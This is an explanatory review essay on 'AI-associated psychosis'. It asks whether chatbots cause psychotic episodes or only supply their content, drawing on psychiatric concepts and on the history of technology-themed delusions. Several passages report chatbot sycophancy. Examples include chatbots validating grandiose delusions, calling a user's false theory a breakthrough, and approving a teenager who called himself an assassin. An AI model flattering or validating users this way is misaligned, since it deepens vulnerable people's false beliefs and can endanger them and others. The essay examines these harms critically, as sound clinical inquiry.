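# Do conversational AI systems cause psychotic episodes or only supply their content?

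## What has been reported, and what do the terms mean?

AI-associated psychosis, popularly called "AI psychosis", is psychosis that appears or worsens while a person is heavily using a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Since 2025, journalists, relatives and psychiatrists have described people who came to believe, over days or weeks of conversation, that they had made a world-changing discovery, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. No diagnostic manual lists the condition, and psychiatrists disagree about whether the chatbot brings on these episodes, worsens an existing illness, or only supplies the content of delusions in a person who is falling ill.

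### The clinical words

A person in psychosis has lost at least some contact with reality. The typical signs are delusions and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not), according to *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Some people also speak incoherently or behave in ways that make no sense in the situation. A woman who hears a voice criticising her in an empty flat, and concludes that the neighbours are broadcasting it through the wall, is psychotic. Psychosis is a symptom, not a diagnosis, according to North Dakota Health and Human Services' *What is Psychosis?*. It can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, and NIMH also lists sleep deprivation, certain prescription medicines and the misuse of alcohol or drugs as possible causes. Psychosis has no single cause, and genetic risk, differences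 in brain development and stress or trauma seem to combine to produce it.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. For example, a man has a delusion if he believes that a television newsreader is sending him coded messages and takes the station's denial as another message. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the two main diagnostic manuals. Both the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 require that the belief resist conflicting evidence, and the ICD-11 adds that it must not be normal in the person's culture. Resistance to evidence matters for the chatbot cases. If a chatbot persuades someone that he has founded a new branch of mathematics, and he drops the idea once a mathematician explains the error, he was badly misled but not deluded in this sense.

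Mania is a state of abnormally raised or irritable mood and increased energy. Under the DSM-5-TR, it must last at least a week, or any length of time if the person needs hospital care. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Mania* lists signs including a reduced need for sleep, rapid speech that is hard to interrupt, and racing thoughts. A man who sleeps three hours a night, feels wonderful, talks without pause and starts two companies in a week is probably manic. Mania sometimes includes delusions, making the person both manic and psychotic, as in several of the reported chatbot cases.

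A first episode is the first time a person becomes psychotic. It often follows an early phase that psychiatrists call the prodrome. NIMH's warning signs for this phase include suspiciousness, withdrawal from other people, unusual or overly intense ideas, broken sleep and a sudden drop in grades or job performance. These changes develop gradually. A student might stop seeing friends and grow suspicious of his flatmates months before he says anything plainly delusional. NIMH notes that people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment, so the date of a hospital admission is a poor guide to when the illness began. Someone who started using a chatbot three months before admission may already have been unwell at the time, and a first episode during chatbot use does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

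A chatbot is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to predict likely continuations of what the user has typed. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that a chatbot's answers can therefore sound sympathetic or authoritative with no real comprehension or checked fact behind them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might tell a user who claims to have refuted Einstein that his insight is extraordinary. Most psychiatrists who suspect chatbots of doing harm suspect sycophancy first.

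### From a guess in 2023 to the first clinical papers

Concern about chatbots and psychosis predates the reported cases. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to report, but he had tried the chatbots himself. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that his concern began as a "gut feeling". As Dolan (2025) summarises his reasoning in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, the correspondence feels like one with a living being, yet the user knows it is with a machine. Østergaard thought that this dissonance could set off psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the chatbot readily confirmed far-fetched ideas.

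He then made up examples of what a clinician might one day hear. In one, the patient believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. In another, the patient has been up all night with the chatbot and believes they have devised a plan that will save the planet from climate change. In a third, the patient believes the chatbot's choice of words carries a message for them alone. This is a delusion of reference, the belief that neutral words or events refer specially to oneself. Persecution, grandeur and reference are common themes of psychosis, so although parts of the list now look prophetic, a psychiatrist who expected chatbots only to become part of people's delusions could have written it too.

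In the spring and summer of 2025, the press began to report real cases. *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners had come to treat ChatGPT as a divine mentor or believed they had brought it to life. *The New York Times* described, among others, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation and came to talk to it for up to 16 hours a day. According to Dolan, monthly views of Østergaard's earlier editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. The rise followed the news coverage and coincided with an update to one of OpenAI's models that critics found too sycophantic. Page views measure attention, however, and are weak evidence about illness.

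Østergaard also heard from users, relatives and journalists who described episodes like those he had imagined. People who write to him about his hypothesis have usually already linked the episode to a chatbot, so their accounts could not test it. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" and the hypothesis needed empirical testing. He asked for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patients, interviews with people who had had such episodes, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to a chatbot.

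By August 2025 the label "AI psychosis" was in wide use, though no clinical body had coined it. A *Washington Post* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it had spread online, as "brain rot" and "doomscrolling" had. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the *Post* that there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories" and too little empirical evidence to understand what was happening.

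The early research papers drew on the same stories. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues wrote the most influential one. It used news articles from April to June 2025 detailing 17 cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Reports by treating clinicians followed. An American team published one in December 2025 about a young woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. Another, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), described a man whose mania had followed drug use. Commentary has grown faster than observation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026) found seven articles focused on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

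### What the episodes look like

The central symptom in these accounts is delusion, which tends to be grandiose. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, sort the reported themes into four groups. Users with grandiose delusions believe they have discovered something new about the world. Those with spiritual or religious delusions believe the chatbot is a deity or some other higher authority. Those with romantic delusions believe it truly loves them, and those with paranoid delusions believe it is spying on them or harming the AI they love. Delusions of reference also occur, often together with grandiose ones, as when a patient reads the day's headlines as a call to him personally. Most accounts begin with mundane uses, such as homework or office tasks, and the unusual beliefs develop gradually.

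Few of these themes are new to psychiatry. Grandiose, erotomanic (romantic), persecutory and referential delusions all stand among the ten types that the DSM-5 recognises, which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review from June 2026, lists. Where the reports do look unusual is in what they leave out. Au Yeung and colleagues went through the other recognised symptoms of psychosis one by one:

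- Hallucinations are rare in the reports. Where they occur, they are mostly a matter of interpretation, such as sensing a voice or an intention behind text on a screen.
- Speech seldom falls apart in the way psychiatrists call thought disorder. Some users instead produce great quantities of rambling text together with the chatbot and take over its chains of association.
- Behaviour is seldom purposeless. People neglect sleep, work and family, but they do so for the sake of the chatbot.
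- Patients with schizophrenia often lose interest in company. These users withdraw from people and pour their sociability into the chatbot.
- Some psychotic patients feel that an outside force controls their thoughts, and find it intrusive. The chatbot users hand over their decisions willingly.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, though the pattern would be distinctive if confirmed. Au Yeung and colleagues call their comparison a descriptive synthesis of media and case reports, and say nobody has yet established how frequent or specific the patterns are. They think delusions predominate because chatbots are well placed to influence belief. But hallucinations may instead be underreported, because reporters and doctors often work from chat logs, which preserve a belief in full but may hold no trace of a voice the person heard. Many of the people in the press accounts also never had a structured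 psychiatric assessment. *Characterizing the spiral*, another review from June 2026, warns that it is often unclear whether a case was a new psychotic episode, a flare-up of an undiagnosed illness, or a set of strange beliefs that fell short of delusion.

### The quarrel over the name

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, and a co-author of the American case report, objects to the term "AI psychosis". In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he says that it implies direct causation, "which may not be true", and that he prefers "AI-associated psychosis". He gives the example of a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use might likewise be an early sign of psychosis. Another possibility, Sarma says, is that the person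 would have fallen ill anyway and the chatbot made the episode worse or brought it on sooner. He thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but he does not rule it out.

The wording affects how people read the evidence. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The study defined AI psychosis as psychosis linked with chatbot use, which leaves the cause open. But the article uses the term "AI-induced psychosis" in its opening sentence, then reports a few lines later that the chatbot had rarely precipitated new symptoms. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would think a chatbot had made every patient in the study ill.

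Other clinicians object to the word "psychosis", which is too broad if the reported symptom is nearly always delusion. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions" instead. In popular use, the older label has also come to cover mania without psychotic symptoms and intense emotional dependence on a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer to compare such dependence to a behavioural addiction. They use "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon because the term describes an association without implying a cause.

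Causal language is hard to avoid on this subject, whichever term an author uses. Some authors keep "AI psychosis" but disclaim its causal implication. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use it strictly as a descriptive label, propose no new syndrome and make no causal claims. Yet their stated aim is to clarify how chatbots may "shape the onset or structure" of psychotic experiences, and anything that shapes the onset of an illness plays some part in causing it.

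### Should it be a diagnosis of its own?

Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in August 2026. They suggest that recognition would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, and they draw a comparison with video games. The DSM-5 listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, the ICD-11 later adopted gaming disorder, and awareness of problematic gaming grew. An agreed definition would also let researchers count cases in the same way, help clinicians develop treatments that include limits on chatbot use, allow regulators to log harms as they log the side effects of medicines, and put pressure on chatbot companies.

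These arguments concern the category's usefulness, and a category can be useful without marking out a separate illness. Most of the benefits also do not depend on a diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to take a "technological history" (which chatbots, how many hours, at what time of night, and how attached the person is) whether or not the category is adopted. Only one of their arguments bears on whether the condition is distinct. They say that people have long had delusions about machines, but that a machine that helps to build and elaborate the delusion is arguably new. The nearest existing idea is folie à deux, or shared delusion, in which one person adopts another's delusion through close contact.

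They give several arguments against recognition. Psychiatrists already record the stresses that precede an episode, and could add chatbot use to that list. Many of the patients may fit an existing diagnosis, such as the ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, or be having a relapse of an earlier illness. Dramatic cases are the most likely to be reported in the news or in journals, and nobody has good figures on the many people who use chatbots intensively and stay well. The label may stigmatise patients and draw attention away from other harms, such as constant reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder. A widely publicised diagnosis can also change the people it describes, because they may learn from the news or a chatbot to understand their experience in its terms.

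Present evidence favors caution about a separate diagnosis. Such a diagnosis would need either a reliably different clinical picture or a known cause. The evidence for a different clinical picture comes from press stories and a small number of case reports, and the cause is disputed. Kumari and Otermans think the media reports and personal accounts illustrate that long interactions with chatbots "can indeed give rise to" new or worsening delusions in certain people. *Characterizing the spiral* reviews much of the same material and concludes that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

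When a person becomes psychotic during intense use of a chatbot, did the chatbot help cause the episode, hasten it or make it worse? Or did it only supply content for an illness that had already begun, and that may have led to the heavy use?

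## What separates causing an episode from supplying its content?

If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode, the person would not have had the episode without it. If the chatbot only hastened the episode, it would have happened later, and if the chatbot only gave it a theme, it would have happened anyway with a different theme. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. People who argue about "AI psychosis" often have different possibilities in mind.

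Take an invented patient, Nadia, a student of 23 whose uncle has schizophrenia. In January her boyfriend leaves her, and she spends several hours a night talking to a chatbot, mostly about patterns in the prime numbers. By late February she is sleeping four hours a night and tells her sister that the primes contain a code that predicts earthquakes. The chatbot has agreed that this is a breakthrough. In mid-March doctors admit her to hospital with a first episode of psychosis, and after six weeks she recovers. At least six accounts fit these facts:

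- (a) The chatbot produced the episode. Without it, Nadia would have grieved, slept badly for a month and never become psychotic.
- (b) The chatbot hastened the episode. Without it, she would have stayed well until October, when exams and a few nights of heavy cannabis use would have made her ill.
- (c) The chatbot worsened the episode. Without it, she would still have fallen ill in March, but with more doubt about her code, and she would have recovered in two weeks.
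- (d) The chatbot supplied the theme. Without it, she would have been just as ill for just as long, but convinced that the neighbours were watching her through the wall.
- (e) The heavy use was an early sign. Nadia was already falling ill in December. She was sleepless and saw patterns everywhere, and she turned to the chatbot because it was available at three in the morning. Without it, she would have filled notebooks with the same primes and the same earthquakes.
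- (f) The two coincided. Nadia was writing her thesis on prime numbers with the chatbot's help and would have spent those nights on it anyway. The illness came in its own time and took its theme from the thesis.

Removing the chatbot would not change the episode in (e) or (f). The two cases differ in whether Nadia would have sat up with the chatbot if she had not been ill. She would have if the use was a coincidence, but not if it was an early sign of the illness.

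Something else may also cause both the chatbot use and the illness. The break-up could have sent Nadia to the chatbot for company and separately set off her psychosis. *The Relationship between PID-5 Personality Traits and Mental States*, a study of young adults at risk of psychosis, allows for a similar possibility with personality, which may shape how an illness looks, help cause it, or share an underlying cause with it. In the list above, a shared cause belongs with coincidence, because the chatbot did nothing to the illness and the illness did not drive the use. Unlike pure chance, though, a shared cause would make heavy users more likely than other people to become psychotic even if the chatbot harmed none of them, so it is much more misleading.

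Account (a) can't be combined with the others, because if Nadia would never have become psychotic without the chatbot, there is no other episode to compare with the real one in date, severity or theme. But (b), (c) and (d) can be true in any combination. A chatbot might give an earthquake theme to a psychosis that was coming anyway, and also keep it going for four more weeks by supplying fresh "evidence" every night. Showing that the chatbot supplied the content therefore does not show that it *only* supplied the content. The theme can also cause harm. A patient who believes that her food is poisoned may stop eating, while an equally ill patient who believes that she is secretly royal may eat normally.

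### Causes that act only in vulnerable people

A chatbot can be a cause of a psychotic episode even if the patient was predisposed to psychosis. Peanuts are harmless to most people, but when someone with a peanut allergy eats one and collapses, the peanut and the allergy both caused the collapse.

The standard version of this idea in psychiatry is the stress-vulnerability model, which Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a person with a given vulnerability can bear. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, treat the chatbot as a new source of stress, since it is available at all hours and can displace both sleep and human company. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that psychosis begins at ten points of strain. Nadia's inherited vulnerability counts for six, the break-up for two and the nights with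 the chatbot for two. She reaches ten, and without any one of the three she would have stayed below it. All three are causes by the same test, so there is no point in asking which was the *real* one. A classmate with a vulnerability of one could go through the same break-up and nights with the chatbot and reach only five.

The arithmetic also shows why (a) and (b) are hard to separate. Without the chatbot, Nadia has eight points in March, and whether she ever falls ill depends on what happens in the following years. In Gavin's *AI and psychosis*, Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, lists typical triggers: a first experience with a strong drug, a break-up, or the sudden loss of a relative, a pet or a job. Most young adults will experience several of these. A doctor who has known a patient for six weeks can therefore hardly claim that, without the chatbot, decades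 would have passed without an episode. Hastening an episode also matters in itself, since seven more healthy months might have let Nadia finish her degree. Taylor thinks that a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new kind of trigger. He had heard of such cases but not yet treated one, so his view rests mainly on analogy with the older triggers.

Asking what would have happened without the chatbot also requires saying what would have taken its place. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that even where a chatbot seems to have set off new symptoms, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people. These habits can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If lost sleep caused Nadia's episode, an online game might have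 had the same effect, and so might a chatbot that told her at four in the morning that her theory was wrong. Her chatbot use would still be a cause of the episode, but the chatbot's agreement would not be. Anyone who blames sycophancy in particular therefore has to compare the real chatbot with a less agreeable one, not just with no chatbot at all.

### Jaspers on form, content and reaction

More than a century ago, the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers distinguished the form of a mental experience from its content. The content is what the experience is about, and the form is how the person experiences it, for instance as a perception, an idea or a judgement. *Understanding delusions* (Kiran and Chaudhury, 2009) traces the distinction to Kant and repeats Jaspers' example of hypochondria, in which the same content, a fear of illness, can take the form of a voice, a compulsive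 thought, an exaggerated worry or a delusion.

Nadia's idea of a code in the primes could likewise have been a daydream, or a theory she defended too heatedly. The chatbot may well have given it to her, but that does not explain why the idea became a delusion. Jaspers meant the distinction between form and content for describing experiences, and he deliberately left their origins out of it. It therefore leaves open whether weeks of agreement from the chatbot could turn a half-believed theory into a delusion. If they did, the chatbot would have affected the form as well as the content.

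Jaspers used another concept, reactive psychosis, to address the question of origins. He described it in a 1913 paper, available in English translation in Sass's *Anthology of German Psychiatric Texts* (2007). A reactive psychosis closely follows an experience, its content is understandably connected to that experience, and the patient afterwards returns to his earlier state. Later psychiatrists turned these features into tests of timing, theme and course.

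Jaspers' first example was a labourer he called Moritz Klink. In May 1911 Klink's wife ran off with their lodger, Martin Bauer. Some weeks later Klink saw smoke from revolvers firing at him from a roof, heard Bauer threatening to shoot him, and spent an evening in a hospital cell striking out at Bauer, who was not there. The acute psychosis lasted two days, and he recovered fully in about three weeks. In 1912 his wife left again. Within weeks he had a second psychosis, which lasted seven days, and again he recovered. According to Jaspers, these were the only two times she left him.

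Klink meets all three tests in both episodes, which is stronger evidence than either episode alone. Even so, other causes may have contributed. He drank about four litres of beer on a normal working day, and during the first episode his landlady heard him describe rats, mice and tigers in his room, visions that doctors associate with alcohol withdrawal. He maintained that he had drunk no more than usual before either episode. Jaspers, too, thought his wife's departure was only part of the explanation. He presented Klink as a case of schizophrenia, in the broad sense the word had then, in which a life event had provoked a reaction.

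### Why a matching theme proves so little

Jaspers himself warned against reading too much into the content of a psychosis. He described psychoses that an emotional shock merely sets off, which is (b) in Nadia's list. For example, a mania may follow a bereavement but would have come sooner or later anyway, and it then runs its own course. He also noted that a spontaneous episode can take its content from the patient's latest experience, which is (d). A delusion has to be about something, and whatever has recently occupied the person is the most readily available material.

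Earlier psychiatrists had found "psychic causes" in 60 to 70 per cent of their cases. Jaspers thought this figure showed only that psychiatrists could connect the content of many illnesses with something in the patient's earlier life. He held that an understandable connection is not evidence of a causal one. In one of his examples, everyone can understand how gloomy autumn weather might drive a person to suicide, but suicides peaked in spring.

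The same caution applies to chat logs. Suppose Nadia's family finds 2,000 messages about primes and earthquakes. We would expect such messages if the chatbot produced, hastened or worsened her psychosis by working on her theory, but also if it merely supplied the theme. If she was already ill in December, she typed her delusion into the chatbot because it was all she could think about. If it was all a coincidence, the primes came from her thesis. All six accounts predict that the messages would match her delusion, so the match doesn't help us tell which account is right.

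A cause also doesn't have to appear in the content of the episode. Jaspers gave exhaustion and hunger as examples of things that can bring on an abnormal mental state by purely physical means, without being reflected in its content. If the chatbot harmed Nadia by keeping her awake, it could have caused a psychosis about her neighbours that never involved chatbots or prime numbers. Clinicians who look for AI-associated psychosis only among patients with delusions about AI would miss her.

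Timing and course distinguish cause from content somewhat better, though both are hard to apply to chatbots. Marneros and Pillmann explain in *Acute and Transient Psychoses* that under the DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, clinicians were meant to consider whether the severe stress preceding a brief psychosis was a consequence of the illness. A man who becomes psychotic a month after losing his job may have lost it because he was already behaving strangely. Clinicians were told to consider the order of events, ask a spouse or friend how the person was functioning beforehand, and check whether the person had reacted similarly to stress in the past. These questions are useful for chatbots too. But the DSM-IV criteria concerned events that would distress almost anyone, and those in the ICD-10, the international manual of the same period, concerned stress within about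 two weeks of the first symptoms. Chatbot use usually builds up over months, so there is no obvious day from which to count.

The test based on the course of the illness is whether symptoms fade once the suspected cause is gone. Treatment can easily make the result hard to interpret. *Psychotic depression associated with Graves' disease* describes a patient with an overactive thyroid whose severe agitation improved within days of starting electroconvulsive therapy, before the doctors had given any thyroid medicine and while hormone levels were still high. This is evidence against the thyroid as the only cause of the agitation, but thyroid disease could still have helped to start the episode. A chatbot user who enters hospital may lose their phone, start an antipsychotic and sleep for nine hours, all on the same day. Their recovery would then be very weak evidence that losing access to the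 chatbot had helped.

### Birnbaum's factors

The psychiatrist Karl Birnbaum supplied the terms that this debate still uses. According to BIAPSY's *Birnbaum, Karl*, an entry in a biographical archive of psychiatry, he opposed explaining psychosis by heredity alone and studied how pathogenic and pathoplastic factors interact. A pathogenic factor helps to cause the illness. A pathoplastic factor, such as culture or personality, shapes its expression. Around 1900, for example, a German patient with psychosis from late-stage syphilis might believe that he was the Kaiser, while a Russian patient might believe that he was the Tsar. The infection caused the psychosis in both cases, and the patient's country shaped the delusion.

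The choice between cause and content is cruder than the scheme in Birnbaum's 1923 book, which had five kinds of factor. *Classification of Psychosis* (Ban and Ucha Udabe, 1990) lists them as predisposing, preforming, pathogenetic, provoking and pathoplastic. Nadia's family history would be predisposing, and her lifelong taste for patterns perhaps preforming. The chatbot could have been both pathoplastic, by supplying the earthquake content, and provoking, by setting off the illness in March rather than October. A debate limited to cause and content has no good place for a provoking factor, so one side tends to count it as the cause and the other to dismiss it.

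The scheme works best when doctors can test for the underlying illness independently, as they can with syphilis. They have no such test for most psychoses. Ban and Ucha Udabe similarly criticize the old division between reactive psychoses and those that arise from within. They argue that the two groups had no distinctive clinical features, so the division produced no testable hypotheses about which illnesses exist. The older psychiatrists' distinctions are useful, but there is no reliable way to tell from one patient's symptoms which of them applies.

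### The early-sign account

The simplest illustration of (e) is Karthik Sarma's patient with bipolar disorder, for whom taking many showers is a sign that a manic episode is starting. Sarma adds in UCSF Magazine that people at the start of an episode may also be more likely to talk about their delusions while using a chatbot. That would explain the content of the chat logs as well as the hours spent chatting. One would expect a person who is becoming psychotic with a chatbot at hand to produce a long, strange transcript, just as a patient before chatbots might have left a stack of strange letters.

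The account fits the prodrome, the early phase of psychosis, since broken sleep, withdrawal from friends and intense new ideas could each increase a person's chatbot use. Sarma's group is now collecting chatbot logs from patients who agree to share them and looking for markers of illness in the text. The project would make sense even if the chatbots had done no harm.

The account has two weaknesses. First, psychosis often begins so gradually that a defender can always suppose the illness started a little before the heavy use did, whatever the records show. To be worth testing, the account needs independent evidence of earlier change, such as a sister who noticed in December that Nadia had stopped sleeping. Second, the comparison with showers is incomplete, because a shower presumably has no effect on the mania. Lost sleep would be a closer comparison, since it is an early sign of mania and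 can also make it worse. Nadia may have turned to the chatbot because she was falling ill, and the chatbot may then have kept her awake and agreed with her until she was much worse. In that case, (e) would correctly explain why the heavy use began, and (c) would correctly describe its effect.

### Four roles for a chatbot

The best-known attempt to classify the new cases is by Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, who contributed the patient's perspective. They sort cases by the chatbot's role, and a study of patient records at Vanderbilt has since applied their scheme. The table compares the chatbot roles, as Torous explains them in the Harvard Gazette, with the six accounts.

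| Role | What the chatbot does | Accounts it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of psychosis | (a) or (b) |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms in a person with a known history | (c), but also (a) or (b) if a patient who was well relapses |
| Co-author | Encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time | (a), (b), (c) or (d) |
| Object | Becomes the thing that the delusion is about | (d), with or without (b) and (c), or else (a) |

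No role corresponds to a single account, partly because the scheme sorts patients by their history as well as by what the chatbot did. Torous's example of an amplifier is a patient who manages a diagnosed illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps her up all night and cuts her off from other people. If she would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot caused that relapse, even though she already had the illness. Torous describes the catalyst role in two ways, once as a trigger in someone with no previous psychosis and once as a trigger in someone who was unlikely to develop the illness at all. Nadia meets the first description but may not meet the second, because her uncle has schizophrenia. Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, summarises the typology with a broader amplifier role that includes the early, pre-psychotic phase. A person in that phase who has not yet seen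 a doctor could count as a catalyst case or an amplifier case, depending on which summary a clinician follows.

The chatbot's role as the object of a delusion is clearer. In an example of (d), Torous imagines a person who is developing schizophrenia, grows suspicious and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says the schizophrenia would probably continue if the chatbot were taken away. But a chatbot could also persuade a person that it was conscious, which would make it both the catalyst and the object of the same delusion.

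"Co-author" is the hardest role to place, because it describes how the chatbot took part, not what difference it made. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had responded with approval when he called himself an assassin, and Torous thinks it helped move him from idea to action. Without the chatbot, he might never have formed the plan, he might have formed it but stayed at home, or he might have gone to Windsor anyway. The chat logs are consistent with all three. The second possibility is also awkward for the six accounts. If the chatbot left his beliefs as they were but made him act on them, it made the episode more dangerous without making the symptoms stronger. It seems best to count this under (c) and to judge the severity of an episode by what the person does as well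 as what he believes.

Torous says he is comfortable calling the catalyst role very rare, mostly because the wave of patients he expected after reading the news never reached his clinic. That is reasonable evidence against a large epidemic but weak evidence about individual cases, since patients seldom arrive with a correct account of what made them ill. He also complains that any case involving AI now gets the label "AI psychosis". His own typology only partly fixes this, because it has no role for a chatbot that made no difference. Under (e) and (f), Nadia's chatbot made no difference to her illness, but a clinician choosing among the four roles would probably still call it a co-author.

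## What do two centuries of technology-themed delusions show?

Psychiatrists have described delusions involving machines or media since 1810. Some psychiatrists now see the chatbot cases as the latest in this series. They think radio and television supplied the content of earlier patients' delusions but did not make them ill, and that chatbots now do the same. The historical record supports part of that conclusion.

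### The air loom and the influencing machine

James Tilly Matthews, a Welsh tea-broker, went to France after the Revolution on a one-man mission to make peace with Britain. Turner (2004) recounts in *The Influencing Machine* that the Jacobins jailed him and released him three years later as a "dangerous madman". Back in London in 1796, he interrupted Parliament to accuse the government of "traitorous venality", and he ended up in Bethlem Hospital (Bedlam). He believed that French agents had put a magnet in his brain and that a gang of seven, hiding at London Wall, was using a machine he called the air loom to control and torture him. The machine, as he described it, ran on barrels of foul gas and sent out magnetic waves. One torture, "lobster cracking", felt like being crushed in a giant pair of toothed crackers.

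John Haslam, the hospital's apothecary, published the case in 1810 as *Illustrations of Madness*. Matthews's family wanted him released and had found experts who testified that he was sane, so Haslam printed the delusion in embarrassing detail to rebut them. The book is hostile to Matthews but quotes him at length.

The air loom was up to date for its time. Fuchs, in *Being a Psycho-Machine*, traces its workings to the mechanised textile industry, the new chemistry of gases, and mesmerism, a fashionable healing method that Matthews had come across in Paris. Before industrialisation, according to Fuchs, people who felt that an outside force controlled them blamed demons or magic. In a letter of December 1796 that Fuchs cites, Matthews accused England's political enemies of secret "machinations", before he believed in any machine. So the suspicion probably came first, and the loom gave it a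 specific form. Because nobody had ever built an air loom, one can't have made Matthews ill, so his case is a poor guide to what a real device might do.

Victor Tausk, a follower of Freud, wrote the classic paper on such "influencing machines" in 1919. One of his patients, Natalija A., was a 31-year-old former philosophy student who had been deaf for years and communicated in writing. She believed that an electrical machine made in Berlin had controlled her for six and a half years. She said it looked like her, had batteries for internal organs, and was operated by a college professor she had turned down. When he struck it, she felt the pain. As the analysis went on, she described the machine as flatter and less human. Tausk concluded that an influencing machine starts as a double of the patient, whose own body has come to feel alien, and gradually turns into a mechanism.

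If Tausk was right, patients bring in the technology last, to explain something they already feel. But his theory relied heavily on the case of Natalija A., who broke off the analysis because she thought the machine was controlling him too. Tausk also noticed that the machines his patients described could do far more than the technology they were based on. The patients invoked every force known to science, yet thought that even "all the discoveries of mankind" could not explain what the machine did.

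### From television to the internet

Later patients had delusions about devices they owned. *On the Spectrums*, the introduction to a book about such delusions, retells a case that a psychiatrist published in 1955. A man who watched his family's new television for hours at a time heard an announcer tell viewers to brush their teeth, and he rushed to the bathroom and brushed his. *On the Spectrums* also points out that psychiatrists have recorded few if any delusions about toasters, staplers or riding lawnmowers. Most technology-themed delusions concern electronics and electronic media. Many homes with a television also had a toaster, so a device's presence in the home is evidently not enough to make it the subject of a delusion. Devices seem more likely to feature in delusions if they carry messages or if someone could be controlling them from a distance.

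The internet began to appear in delusions within a few years of reaching ordinary homes. *‘The algorithm is hacked’* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 report of a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. *Delusions About the Internet* (Catalano, Catalano and colleagues) describes two more men who thought the internet controlled them. *Internet-related Delusional Disorder* (Kuo and Hwu) reviews 16 cases published between 1997 and 2005. Fuchs mentions a patient who blamed Bill Gates personally when his computer crashed, and a woman who felt that someone was watching her through a webcam and later believed that a chip in her brain was spreading everything she saw over the internet.

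Several authors have described patients who had delusions about the internet but no experience of it, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 sources. These cases are the best evidence that a technology can supply the content of a delusion without causing the illness. Being online can't have made these patients ill, but they could easily have heard of the internet from the news. For the same reason, a delusion about AI does not show that the patient has ever used a chatbot.

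It is unclear how typical these patients are. *Ever-present threats from information technology* (Mason, Stevenson and Freedman, 2014) describes almost all the reported patients as relatively unfamiliar with technology, but a case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Delivering email directly to the mind* (2007) describes most as young people, often with particular experience of the internet. Both generalise from a small number of case reports.

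Mason and colleagues also surveyed 181 people from outside the clinic. Among the 131 who did not work in IT, "cyber-paranoia" was higher in people who knew less about technology, and it was unrelated to ordinary suspiciousness. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar machines cause delusions, because agreeing that computers are changing children's brains for the worse, as many mentally healthy parents do, counted towards the cyber-paranoia score.

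A film can supply a theme too. In 2012 Joel and Ian Gold described five patients who believed that their lives were being filmed and broadcast to the world as a television programme. The patients referred explicitly to *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man in that position. Gold and Gold saw the belief as a mixture of persecution, grandeur and reference, and wrote that "the basic motifs of delusion are both universal and rather small in number" (quoted by Burns and colleagues). The experience behind the belief is older than the film, which added a plot that patients could refer to. According to Fuchs, patients at the start of a psychosis often feel that they are on a stage and that unknown powers are arranging the world around them as a performance. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad had named this kind of experience apophany, or "revelation", before the film came out.

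### Counting themes in hospital records

Case reports cannot show how common a theme is, so several teams have gone through ordinary hospital records.

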